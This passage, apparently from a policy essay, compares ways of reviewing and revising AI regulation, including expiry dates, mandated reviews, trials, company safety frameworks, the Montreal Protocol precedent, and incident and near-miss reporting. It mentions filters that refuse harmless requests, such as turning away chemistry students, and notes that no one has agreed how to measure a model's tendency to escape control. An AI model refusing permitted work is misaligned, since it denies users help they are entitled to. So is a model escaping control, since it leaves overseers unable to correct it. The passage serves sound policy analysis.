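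| Design | If nobody acts | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The measure ends | Measures with organised supporters, who will ask for a renewal |
| Required review | The rule stays as it is | Rules that protect scattered people |
| Trial period | Whatever officials announced beforehand | Effects that appear within months and can be undone |
| Goals in law, means left to companies | Companies keep adjusting their methods | Fast-changing technology, if outsiders can check the results |

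An expiry date suits a federal override of state laws, because the companies that benefit would have to persuade Congress to renew it. It suits a safety rule less well, because the people the rule protects may not know it exists and so may not push for its renewal. Even organised supporters can fail to secure renewal in time, as happened in 2025, when the antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information lapsed.

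Required reviews keep the protection in place but are easy to neglect. American law requires agencies to review rules that heavily burden small businesses within ten years of issuing them, and many of these reviews change nothing. The Clean Air Act requires a review of air quality limits every five years. EPA has often been late, but its reviews led it to tighten the ozone limit in 2008 and 2015. As passed in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to check the lists of high-risk and banned uses every year and to publish its first full review by August 2029. By then the duties on AI used in hiring and credit will have applied for only twenty months.

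Trials work when officials measure the effects and say beforehand who will decide. Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city centre for seven months in 2006. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, the city's voters narrowly approved the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Drivers from neighbouring towns also paid, and several of those towns voted against it, but the government went by the city's result. A trial can show how large a side effect is, but it doesn't settle whose objections count. A government could run a trial of a human review rule or a filter, but not of the release of model weights.

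Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that fixed rules suit AI badly because the systems differ so much and change so fast. They would instead require each company to identify its risks, plan for them and keep monitoring, which leaves it some flexibility. California's SB 53 takes this approach by having developers write their own safety frameworks. There is some evidence that it can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories subject to state planning requirements cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent, though the effect faded after about six years.

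The objection to letting companies decide is that each one judges its own tradeoffs. It will give its lost sales far more weight than harm to strangers. It can also be too strict. A developer that fears a scandal may use a filter that refuses thousands of chemistry students, because their annoyance does the company little harm. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address part of this objection. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), an auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own framework, and the very largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. Neither check covers the harm that excessive caution does to users.

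A regulator could instead update detailed rules itself. Khan warns that such a regulator is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Consulting the public and publishing the reasons for each change reduce this danger but slow the process.

### The treaty that kept changing

Planned review has worked best in protecting the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s and to review the evidence at least every four years. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. By comparison, NHTSA corrected its airbag rule only after airbags had killed children.

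The parties also dealt with a risk that phasing out CFCs had created. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFCs too. The correction took more than twenty years, partly because the treaty was originally meant only to protect the ozone layer.

The reviews were effective because each country reports every year how much of each chemical it makes and trades, and because the parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. The treaty also had the advantage that scientists could measure the ozone layer, but Khan points out that nobody has agreed how to measure a model's tendency to escape control.

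### What to record from the first day

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. From 2028 the department would give Congress a yearly report on incidents. Nearly all of this concerns the target risk. A later review would also need figures on the harm done by the rules:

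- how many days each release waited, and for which step
- how often filters refused harmless requests, from a published sample
- how many conversations staff read, how many users they reported to the police, and what the police found
- hours spent on compliance, by size of company
- computing used for checks
- how much people used each model, so that analysts can calculate rates

Totals are enough for most of these, so the regulator needn't store people's conversations. Collection should start before the rule takes effect, because nobody can reconstruct later what happened before the rule. European authorities have a year before the main duties on high-risk systems begin, and they could use it to record how those systems perform now.

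A regulator will rarely be able to tell whether a rule works from serious incidents alone. Suppose it receives 20 reports of serious incidents in the year before a rule and 12 in the year after. If the rule had no effect, chance would still produce a fall at least that large about one time in nine. If near misses fell from 200 to 120, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Developers therefore need to report near misses as well, under a definition that stays the same from year to year.
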